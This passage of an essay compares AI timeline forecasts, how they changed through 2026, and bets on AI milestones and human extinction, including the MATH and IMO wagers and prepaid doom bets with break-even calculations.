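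The last disagreement was about whether AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement. Kokotajlo said in 2023 that his team at OpenAI could work about ten times faster with AI engineers. Habryka objected that engineers do not produce more chips. Kokotajlo replied that about half of recent progress had come from better algorithms, which need no new factories. Cotra expected a tenfold speed-up eventually, after companies had learned to use the first AI engineers and those engineers had improved themselves.

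The forecasts depended heavily on whether AI would reach the remote-job milestone while laboratories could still grow quickly just by spending more. Cotra thought that period would last three or four years, after which progress would need new data centres and chip factories. She gave a 25% chance that AI would reach the milestone during that period, while Kokotajlo thought it probably would. A modest disagreement about how much computing power AGI needs could therefore lead to a large disagreement about when it will arrive.

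### Erdil's case for later dates

In 2025 Epoch recorded a discussion between Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had about the longest and shortest timelines on its staff, respectively. Erdil's median for the start of several years of economic growth above 5% was about 35 years away, and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett noted that he differed from Erdil about as much as he did from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whose dates were even earlier than Barnett's.

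Erdil's main argument begins with how much people differ in ability. Taking chess programs from club level to world champion level required roughly a 100,000-fold increase in computing power. Human brains differ very little in size or energy use, so such a wide range of skill suggests that evolution never optimized people for chess. By contrast, almost everyone can assemble furniture. When people's abilities are that similar, evolution has probably been optimizing them for a long time, and they will be harder for machines to match. This is a version of Moravec's paradox, which holds that things people find easy are often hard for machines.

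Erdil puts planning, adapting to changed circumstances and competently finishing simple tasks among these old, well-optimized abilities. In five years, AI had gone from being worse at competitive programming than almost any human programmer to being among the best, but it had improved much more slowly at agency. Anthropic's Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it had seen plenty of written walkthroughs.

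He also doubts that brilliant AI scientists would transform the economy by themselves. Mathematics is one input to technology among perhaps hundreds, so automating it leaves the other bottlenecks in place. Barnett agreed that most of the value would come from AI doing ordinary work. Even if AI matched people at everything and was cheap to run, Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would exceed 30% a year.

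The argument about mathematics has held up fairly well, as AI has since solved famous open problems with little visible effect on GDP. The argument about agency looks weaker, given how quickly METR's time horizons have grown. According to Patel, Erdil himself now expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

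In 2023 he accepted a similar test, saying that his timelines would move substantially towards Cotra's if an AI could get decent at an unfamiliar type of game after about an hour of play. An AI that needed long training on each game could meet his new prediction without passing that test, so the prediction is consistent with his still-late dates.

Erdil was also wrong about revenue. In 2023 he expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year in ten years. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached an annualized $100 billion by July 2026, so at least one of them passed his figure in under three years. Erdil regards revenue as better evidence than test scores because customers pay for useful work, so this was a serious miss by his own standard. By the time of the discussion, he had already cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30.

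Barnett asked Erdil why he did not "update all the way". Someone who expects future evidence to shorten their timeline should shorten it now. Erdil answered that he had not changed his mind often enough to suspect a bias. He has since moved his forecast earlier two more times, to 2045 and then to 2040. A good forecaster can make several revisions in the same direction by chance, but these revisions make Barnett's question harder to dismiss than it was in 2025.

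### How the estimates moved

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI has moved both earlier and later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) traces it from about 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 in late 2022. The first two medians are rough reconstructions from probabilities he gave at the time. His median stayed at 2027 until January 2025, then moved to 2028 in February, the end of 2029 in August and December 2030 by January 2026.

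In 2021 his colleague Eli Lifland forecast a much later date, 2060, but by April 2025 he had moved it up to 2031. By November he had pushed it back to 2035, first because of corrections to the group's forecasting model and then because of early results from a new model.

The two men were therefore pushing their dates back just as the public came to associate them with 2027. In April 2025 they and their co-authors had published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes people in 2027. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Filan asked how literally readers should take the date. Lifland replied that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that by publication that year was close to the most likely one for everyone on the team. Several newspapers later compared that most likely year with the group's new medians, which made the forecasts seem to have moved more than they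 had.

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median dates for automated coding earlier again, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo now thought METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He had also decided that an 80% time horizon of one year of human work, rather than three, would be enough to automate coding. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so on a simple extrapolation the lower threshold alone moves his date about six months earlier.

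The next revision was larger. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, had given only a 50% chance that AI would replace a company's human researchers before 2029. Now all of them expected it in 2027. But METR was uncertain about the size of the speed-up, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

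With Erdil also moving earlier, we can compare the two ends of the original dialogue over time:

| Date of estimate | Kokotajlo's median wait | Erdil's median wait | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 4 years | 40 years | 36 years | 10 |
| Early 2025 | 3.5 years | 30 years | about 27 years | about 9 |
| Early 2026 | 5 years | 20 years | 15 years | 4 |
| November 2026 | about 1 year | about 13 years | about 12 years | about 13 |

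The gap in years has shrunk by two-thirds, but the ratio is slightly higher than at the start. These figures are rough because the milestones differ. In the last row, Kokotajlo's milestone is superintelligence and Erdil's is full automation, which may include physical work.

A ratio also becomes less useful as one of the dates gets close. Lifland, whose median is later than Kokotajlo's, pointed out in August 2026 that if one of them expected AGI in one day and the other in ten days, they should still do much the same things. But a difference of 12 years can lead one person to start a doctorate and the other to decide against it.

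Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities for the next few years have moved closer together. In 2023 Kokotajlo gave AGI by 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gave it 6%, so their odds differed by a factor of about 16. Kokotajlo now puts the chance of superintelligence before 2029 above 50%, and Erdil told Patel he puts it at 10% to 20%. If we take 50% for Kokotajlo, their odds differ by a factor of 4 to 9. Both men agreed that this was not a huge difference.

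The remaining disagreement is mostly the old one about automated research. Erdil doubts that it could produce something like ten years of progress in six months without more chips. METR's estimate is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but it does not show how long the speedup could continue.

Ord reports that Patel's earlier median was 2032 for AI that learns on the job like a human in any white-collar role. Patel changed his mind in November, when he wrote in an essay that AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He still thinks that weak learning on the job holds current models back. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he calls it "totally wrong" to assume that such models can already automate all white-collar work. His new forecast depends on AI research being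 easier to automate than most jobs. Cotra made a similar argument in 2023.

### What a single year leaves out

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the curve mentioned earlier, shows how much information a median leaves out. It was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, so either year would have been accurate in a headline, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

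Ord, in the same Forethought essay, divides this distribution by US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance that the milestone arrives during it | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Any later term, or never | 24% | |

The next term is the most likely, at 35%, but a plan made only for that term would have a 65% chance of being wrong. Spreading the 35% evenly over four years gives 2030 about 9%. The current term's 28% works out at slightly more per year because only about three years of it were left.

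The long interval also explains why the three curves from 2023 could overlap so much. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's 10% date was about one year away and his 90% date about 25 years away. A threefold difference between neighbouring medians is small compared with a 25-fold range within one person's forecast. Ord, whose distribution is even broader, suggests that averaging the three forecasts from 2023 would be a reasonable choice.

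### Laboratory heads and sceptics

People with a public position to defend also make forecasts, usually with less detail. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (20 November 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith calls the argument over an intelligence explosion probably the wrong way to discuss AI safety. In September he had published a guest essay by Ramez Naam, who argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Smith writes a subscription newsletter, and disagreeing with a popular view can attract readers, but he has no AI product to sell.

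Four days before Smith's essay, Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board, gave one of the most alarming forecasts by anyone close to a leading laboratory. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, speaking as a private citizen, saw a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slowed down. He also wanted laboratories to stop working on better algorithms until they could protect their secrets, a pause that would cost OpenAI money. However, he has spent his career in AI safety, a field that gains attention and funding when people believe its problem is urgent.

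Amodei gave his best-known dates in early 2025. In January he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said it would "possibly" arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Anthropic, his company, also predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives that about a 6% chance, using its own definition of powerful AI, but credits Anthropic for making a prediction at all.

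Amodei estimated that building such a system would cost at least tens of billions of dollars, and investors are more likely to provide that money if they think the system is close. Recruits may also prefer a company that expects to succeed soon. But being wrong would hurt him, because anyone can check a date as near as early 2027.

Cotra thinks employees of AI companies have the most hands-on experience with AI but reason less carefully about the wider arguments. She noted that some of them had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, as one might expect from their incentives and the people around them. Erdil is an exception, because he works at Google DeepMind but gives late dates. The AI Futures Project also has an incentive to keep its dates early, since it is best known for a story about 2027, but it published later dates throughout 2025, even though journalists were ready to treat them as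 an admission of error.

### How independent the forecasts are

Forecasters also defer to one another, meaning they adopt other people's estimates as their own. This can be sensible when those people know more. But if ten people give the same date because nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement is little more evidence than one person's opinion.

The forecasts of Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, partly reflect the same judgement, so they are not three independent estimates. In early 2025 Cotra wrote that she now deferred heavily to Greenblatt and to engineers with similar experience. Greenblatt had by then moved about halfway from Cotra's 2023 position to Kokotajlo's. In August 2025 Kokotajlo gave a new median after what he described as a good conversation with Greenblatt.

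Lifland has both resisted other people's timelines and deferred to them. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought people who expected AGI soon were more likely to enter the field. By mid-2024 his median had moved from 2038 to 2035. He told readers of the AI Futures Project that he no longer remembers exactly why, but thinks part of the reason was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

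Opinions across the field can also shift together. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, says early dates became popular in early 2025 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but in the second half of the year forecasts moved even later than before.

Something similar happened in November 2026, after METR reported on Anthropic on the 5th. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward on the 10th. Patel announced his change of mind on the 13th, in an essay he wrote partly with help from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Christiano appeared on Patel's podcast on the 16th, and Olle Häggström, who writes a newsletter about AI risk, published his reaction the next day. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) says that his timelines were already shortening and that the interview added to this. By the 18th, Mowshowitz (2026) had collected such revisions in a single post,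 *Quickly, There's No Time*, along with replies from sceptics.

This was partly a reasonable response to important news, since people who see the same strong evidence should revise their forecasts in the same direction. But if METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is much too high, most of the November revisions are too large for the same reason.

Forecasters who work together or debate each other do not always come to agree. Kokotajlo and Lifland had worked together for about two years by January 2026, and their median forecasts still differed by four years. The Redwood Research essay thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments or discussion, yet its 6% probability for early 2027 was far below what Anthropic was predicting. Erdil has debated Kokotajlo in public twice, three years apart, without adopting his dates.

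A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a crowd. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of r. Then

variance of the average error = variance of one person's error × (r + (1 − r) / n)

If ten forecasters' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging their forecasts cuts the variance to a tenth. If the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, averaging cuts it only to 55%, so the ten are about as informative as 1.8 independent forecasters, and a hundred would be about as informative as two. Nobody knows the real correlation for AI timelines, because there are no past arrivals of AGI to calculate it from. If it is anywhere near 0.5, someone who already follows Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt would learn more from one careful forecaster outside their circle than from several more within it.

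## Bets on test scores and tasks: Barnett and Besiroglu's lost bet and two others

Bets on distant dates tie up money, so people who disagree about timelines tend to bet on nearer milestones, such as an AI system reaching a certain test score. These bets test a timeline only if the milestone is closely linked to the arrival of transformative AI.

### The 2022 offer

In early April 2022, a week of impressive AI papers prompted the post *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* on the discussion forum LessWrong. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. The post's author estimated a greater than 30% chance that AI would be extremely dangerous within three to seven years.

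Two researchers thought this was greatly overstated and offered on 9 April to bet up to $1,000 against it. The next day the author withdrew the call for an alarm but stood by the estimate. Barnett and Besiroglu (2022), in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a set date. The right-hand column below gives Matthew Barnett's opinion of each milestone a year later.

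| Milestone | What had to happen | Barnett's view in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects | AI scores above 80% in every subject | Scores were on course to pass 90% within a few years, and guessing gets 25% |
| A huge training run | A company trains one model with over 10^30 operations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Training runs were doubling in size every six months, and another 3.5 years of that would be enough |
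| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | AI scores above 90% without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| APPS, a programming test | AI solves over 80% of the competition-level problems with a single answer to each | Wrong programs could pass the test's checks |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students | AI wins a gold medal | Gold was probably easier to win than he had assumed |
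| Household robot | A robot washes dishes and puts them away, with no breakages and at close to human speed | Still a good bet |
| Tesla's self-driving software | It makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive further than that in a lifetime |

Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, they wanted 3:1 odds in their favour, so they would collect $3,000 if they won and pay $1,000 if they lost. One person accepted each version, at half the maximum stake. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 for 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 for 2030.

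Helm-Burger therefore needed to be more than 75% sure that at least two milestones would happen by 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of being right. Barnett said at the time that he expected to lose that bet, but he took it because he thought the odds were good enough to make up for the likely loss.

Readers objected that someone could agree with the original post and still refuse the bet. The post gave dangerous AI a probability of just over 30%, while the 2030 bet made sense only for someone at least 75% confident that the milestones would be met. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be that close should consider them much more likely. Another reader noted that Helm-Burger's side could earn at most 33% over nearly eight years. That is about 3.8% a year, less than one would expect from an index fund.

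The "no more than one" rule also made the bet harder for Barnett and Besiroglu to win than it looks. Suppose each milestone had an independent 25% chance of happening by the deadline. The chance of none happening would be 0.75^7, or 13%, and the chance of exactly one would be 7 × 0.25 × 0.75^6, or 31%. That leaves a 56% chance of two or more, so they would probably lose the even-odds bet even though each milestone was unlikely. Real milestones are not independent, because a better model tends to improve on many tests at once. If all seven could only happen together, the chance of losing would fall to 25%.

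### How Barnett and Besiroglu lost

Their first setback came within three months, when Google's Minerva model scored above 50% on MATH, compared with the 6.9% record Barnett had relied on. He downloaded the problems, apparently for the first time, and found that many were simple exercises. The 6.9% had also come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model.

Barnett lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. These are the break-even probabilities, so he no longer expected to gain from either bet. But he moved his median date for AGI only a few years earlier, because he had learned more about the test than about AI.

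In March 2023 Barnett went through the milestones and decided that the offer had been "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with medium or long timelines. Extending existing trends would have shown him that he was likely to lose. He was surprised that so few people had taken the other side. One reader wondered whether people with short timelines believed them as firmly as they said, but he thought most had not looked at the tests closely.

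Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, nearly three years before the first deadline, and paid both winners. It was not clear that any of the milestones had been met. GPT-4, released that week, averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but Barnett doubted it had reached 80% in every one of the 57 subjects. He thought any win would be on a technicality.

Tamay Besiroglu did not concede the bet until 23 December 2023. Even then, AI was some way from the MATH milestone. The best MATH score in Google's comparison of leading models, published that month in *Gemini* (2023), was 53.2%.

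They would have lost even if they had waited. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, passed 90% on MATH in 2024, and AI won gold at the IMO in July 2025. Those two milestones were enough to lose both bets. The robot and self-driving milestones had still not been met in 2025, which fits Barnett's view that he had been right about the dishes.

The terms could also have caused trouble if neither man had conceded. Barnett pointed out, in a comment on Manifold's play-money market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, that he might still win if companies stopped publishing scores on those tests. Another reader would take the 2030 bet only if a deliberate slowdown by the major laboratories would cancel it. When someone asked whether OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 before its release counted as a slowdown, the reader wasn't sure.

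### Why losing need not change a timeline

By the time he conceded, Barnett had already changed his timeline for other reasons. *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022) gave a median of 2047 for transformative AI, down from about 2070. He defined its arrival as the first year in which world output grows by more than 30%, or an event of similar importance. He had concluded from ChatGPT that language models could reason better than he had thought, and a forecasting model he had built gave 2037. He also now expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

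Barnett kept his forecast of 2047 after losing the bet. A reader told him that he should now accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett answered that the date depended on the milestone. Over two years, his median for AI that does very well on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025. He still expected a much longer wait for AI that radically transforms human life, because of regulation, war and other possible setbacks.

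Here is an invented example of two people who agree about a test and disagree about what follows from it:

| | Nora | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| AI passes the test by 2028 | 70% | 70% |
| Transformative AI by 2035, if AI passes | 80% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2035, if AI fails | 20% | 10% |
| Transformative AI by 2035, overall | 62% | 17% |

Nora's overall probability of transformative AI is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%, and Sam's is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10% = 17%. They are 45 percentage points apart, but they can't bet on the test because both give AI a 70% chance of passing. If AI passes, as both expect, Nora moves to 80% and Sam to 20%, which widens the gap to 60 points.

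Suppose Sam had given AI only a 30% chance of passing the test. His overall probability would have been 13%, and he would have bet against Nora at even odds. When AI passed, he would have lost the bet and raised his overall probability to 20%. Barnett was in much the same position. He badly underestimated how well AI would do on the tests, but he had never thought that good scores would quickly lead to a transformed economy.

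A milestone can also come too late to be useful. Several of Barnett's readers thought AI could become dangerous through software alone, without learning to wash dishes or drive a car. Someone with that view could expect AGI by 2028 and still bet against the robot milestone. Barnett found it hard to believe that AGI could be close while AI still failed at such tasks.

Some evidence suggests that success on short-range questions reveals little about who is right in the long run. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and other risks. After 38 of the questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Many of the questions were not about AI, so this is only weak evidence about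 milestone bets on AI timelines.

One remedy is to bet on the economic effects of AI. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and his partner that US output per person will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession cannot win the bet. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) imply a break-even probability of 20%. If Moll and his partner lose, that would be hard to reconcile with a late timeline for transformative AI, but the result may take seven years.

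### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Olympiad gold

Paul Christiano, whose recent forecast appears above, and Eliezer Yudkowsky also bet on the IMO. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the best-known proponents of the view that AI could kill everyone. The two disagreed mainly about whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden. In November 2021 they looked for a nearer-term question on which their predictions would differ, and settled on whether an AI would win IMO gold by 2025.

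Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

They staked no money. Christiano proposed that the winner should receive epistemic credit, meaning that onlookers should trust that person's forecasts more. The usual measure is the logarithm, to base 2, of the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to what happened:

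- If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If no AI does, Christiano gains log₂(92/84) = 0.13 bits.

An onlooker who initially trusted both men equally would give Yudkowsky two-thirds of the weight after a gold medal, or Christiano about 52% without one. Christiano thought it reasonable to shift less weight than this because neither of them had studied the question carefully. Both had also thought gold unlikely, so the winner would only have been less wrong than the other.

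Christiano said in advance how a gold medal would change his other forecasts. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. The first change would roughly double his odds of early arrival, from 1:3 to 2:3, but he would still think transformative AI by 2040 was less likely than not.

He also thought the bet tested few of their deeper disagreements. He had never worked on theorem proving, there was hardly any past trend to extrapolate, and companies had invested little in it because it had little commercial value. Yudkowsky had first suggested questions on which he thought Christiano's picture of the future was more likely to be proved wrong, such as whether the world economy would double within four years before the world ended. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly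 win such a bet until just before the world ended.

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal results. OpenAI tested its model in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Traders on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had argued earlier about whether a newer model solving the 2024 problems would count. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 contest counted. The market closed in December with a "yes", which he confirmed.

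Yudkowsky had won, and his 16% was also closer to the outcome than the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, where superforecasters had given the result a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But the medal showed less about AI than either man might have expected in 2022. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the contest normally has two hard problems but had only one that year. Both companies' models solved the other five problems, which were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and five was just enough for gold. The same models might have missed gold in a more typical year.

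No AI solved the sixth problem at the 2025 IMO, so Christiano's more cautious forecast about the hardest problem held that year. It would have been wrong a year later, since *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got a perfect 42 out of 42 at the IMO in July 2026.

Christiano's timeline has since moved much further than he had planned to move it in response to the medal. In November 2026 he forecast a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, so he must be relying mostly on other evidence.

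### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

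Brundage therefore needs to be at least 91% sure of winning to break even, since 20,000 / 22,000 is 0.91. The odds favor Marcus if he thinks Brundage has less than a 91% chance of winning, so his acceptance reveals very little about what he expects. Both have also promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the result will decide only who chooses the charities.

A panel of judges, chosen by agreement, will decide whether each task was feasible at modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work as a guide. Developers can adapt a system to a task, but cannot build ten separate systems. The judges may count a task that nobody has attempted if they think AI could have done it. With 13 months left, the tasks stand roughly as follows:

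| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and answer questions about it | Plausible, but harder to check than the same task with a book |
| Answer questions about a new novel, including what the text only implies | Probably met; Metaculus users gave it 99% by 2030 |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Models can write them, but one invented fact could spoil the result |
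| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve its puzzles | Doubtful; Erdil's forecast about games on Steam may allow for long practice |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Depends on reliability, as with obituaries |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Close on length, but METR's 27-hour time horizon is for a 50% success rate |
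| Write Pulitzer-quality books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little human help | Probably not met |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little human help | Probably not met |
| Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little human help | Arguably met, if the judges accept mathematics |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check | Probably close; Metaculus users gave it 90% by 2030 |

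The two writing tasks look hardest, though there is little direct evidence on either. *Hurtling through 2026* sets a comparable test for games, producing at least ten hours of a first-rate text adventure from a one-paragraph request, and says AI clearly cannot do this yet. Judges may also disagree about the quality of the writing, which they could not do with an IMO score.

AI is closer to completing the discovery task than most people would have guessed in 2024. OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize Problem is surely comparable to Nobel-winning work. But mathematics has no Nobel Prize, and Marcus and Brundage asked for a "paradigm-shifting" scientific discovery, so the judges will have to decide whether solving an old problem qualifies.

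For the proof task, Marcus and Brundage later specified 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and AI must succeed on all 20. They limited the task to proofs that build on mathematics already in formal libraries or that need only a little extra reading. AI can already write its own formal proofs. Harmonic's AI, for example, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO this way.

If AI fails both writing tasks, Brundage can win only if it succeeds at all of the other eight. If it had an independent 95% chance at each, its chance of doing all eight would be 0.95^8, or 66%, well below the 91% he needs. To reach 91%, it would need an almost 99% chance at each. The tasks are not independent, since one strong model could do well on most of them, so the true chance would be somewhat higher. An early forecast by 54 users on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus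 and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

Marcus and Brundage agreed beforehand that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of AGI, whereas Barnett and his opponents never agreed that reaching their milestones would be. Failing to complete eight tasks would be much weaker evidence against AGI. Very few professional writers win a Pulitzer or an Oscar, so Brundage could lose the bet even if an AI met the expert panel's definition of AGI in 2027, because it failed the two writing tasks and invented one case in a legal brief.

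## Bets on human extinction, paid in advance

Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has little reason to make an ordinary bet on it, because if they were right, nobody would be left to pay or collect. In a footnote to *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction. But several people have done so by having the person who doubts it will happen pay first.

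### What a late payout is worth

A milder form of the problem affects any bet that pays out after advanced AI arrives. Suppose money then keeps only a fraction k of its present value to the winner. A ticket that pays 100 if the event happens is worth 100 × p × k to the buyer, so at a price of 100q it is worth buying only when

p × k > q

In the ticket example above, A gives an event a probability of 60% and B gives it 15%. If A expects money to be half as useful after the event (k = 0.5), the ticket is worth 30 to A. B expects money to be just as useful and wants at least 15, so they can still agree on a price. If A puts k at 0.2, the ticket is worth only 12 to A and no price suits both, although their probabilities still differ by 45 percentage points. If B shared A's view of money, they could trade again, because B would sell for as little as 3. Money is useless after extinction, so k is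 zero and A should pay nothing for a ticket on it.

Money could also lose its value in a very good future, where almost everything is free. *Bets on an Extreme Future* also describes futures in which technology has copied the bettors' minds thousands of times or merged them with others, which would make it hard to say who owes whom.

If MacAskill's side wins its bet with Moll's side on economic growth, the winnings may be worth less by the time they are paid. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, nobody pays until official figures settle the matter, and nobody has put money aside. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, which might have much less left to influence once AI had already transformed the economy. At odds of four to one, MacAskill's side needs a probability of winning above 1 / (1 + 4k), where k is the share of its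 value that the money keeps. The break-even probability is 20% if the money keeps all its value, 33% if it keeps half, and 50% if it keeps a quarter.

In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if annual world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, by the end of 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of either outcome is about 17%, assuming money keeps its value. But the stakes are void if either man dies first, so Karnofsky would gain nothing from predicting a collapse that killed them.

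### How a prepaid bet works

In 2007 Yudkowsky suggested a way round the problem. Suppose Ruth expects the end of the world in 2020 and Leo expects it in 2030. Leo pays Ruth an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value then, Ruth pays Leo two ounces a year until 2030. Whoever is right about the date comes out ahead before the world ends.

In 2012 the economist Garett Jones proposed a prepaid bet, which readers discuss in *Betting on bad futures*. Someone who doubts that the disaster will happen pays the pessimist $1 now, and the pessimist pays back $2 in twelve years if it has not happened.

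Caplan (2017) announced such a bet with Yudkowsky that January. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky will repay $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so he would win even after a catastrophe that killed almost everyone. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the inheritance is worth more than $200.

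Greg Colbourn has taken the pessimist's side more than once. He supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet he made in 2024. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had come to prefer animal welfare to AI safety, gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization he chooses. In April 2026, Colbourn made a bet with Caplan on the same terms as Yudkowsky's, and Caplan paid him $250 in return for a promise of $500.

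To find the break-even probability, compare the bet with an ordinary investment. If the real interest rate is r, each dollar grows to (1 + r)^T in T years. The bet returns two dollars if the world survives, which has a probability of 1 − p. The two are equal when 2(1 − p) = (1 + r)^T, so

p = 1 − (1 + r)^T / 2

For Caplan and Yudkowsky, T is 13 years. At a real interest rate of 2%, a dollar would grow to $1.29 over that time, so p is 1 − 0.65, or about 35%. If both sides can invest or borrow at 2%, someone who thinks the chance of extinction by AI before 2030 is below 35% should want Caplan's side of the bet, and someone who thinks it is higher should want Yudkowsky's.

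| Bet | Paid first | Owed if the world survives, before inflation | Term | Break-even at 2% | Real yearly return if repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 35% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 years | 46% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 3.7 years | 46% | 21% |

When Caplan announced his first bet, he called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. At that rate, $100 would double in 13 years without any bet, and the formula gives a break-even probability of zero.

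His bet with Colbourn has the same deadline, but he announced it on 21 April 2026, so his money doubles in 3.7 years. Interest accounts for much less of the repayment, which raises the break-even to 46%. The difference is much larger per year, since a 35% chance over 13 years is about 3% a year and a 46% chance over 3.7 years is about 15%. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, calls the new bet a much better deal for him, but adds that believers in AI doom should think the opposite, given how fast AI has developed since 2017.

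Grilo did his own calculation, using the 5% a year that shares have historically earned. His €10,000 would have grown by 20% over the term, so he needed to expect at least 60% of the promised €20,000, which meant he would break even at a 40% chance of not being paid. He put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million, so almost all his doubt was about whether Colbourn would pay.

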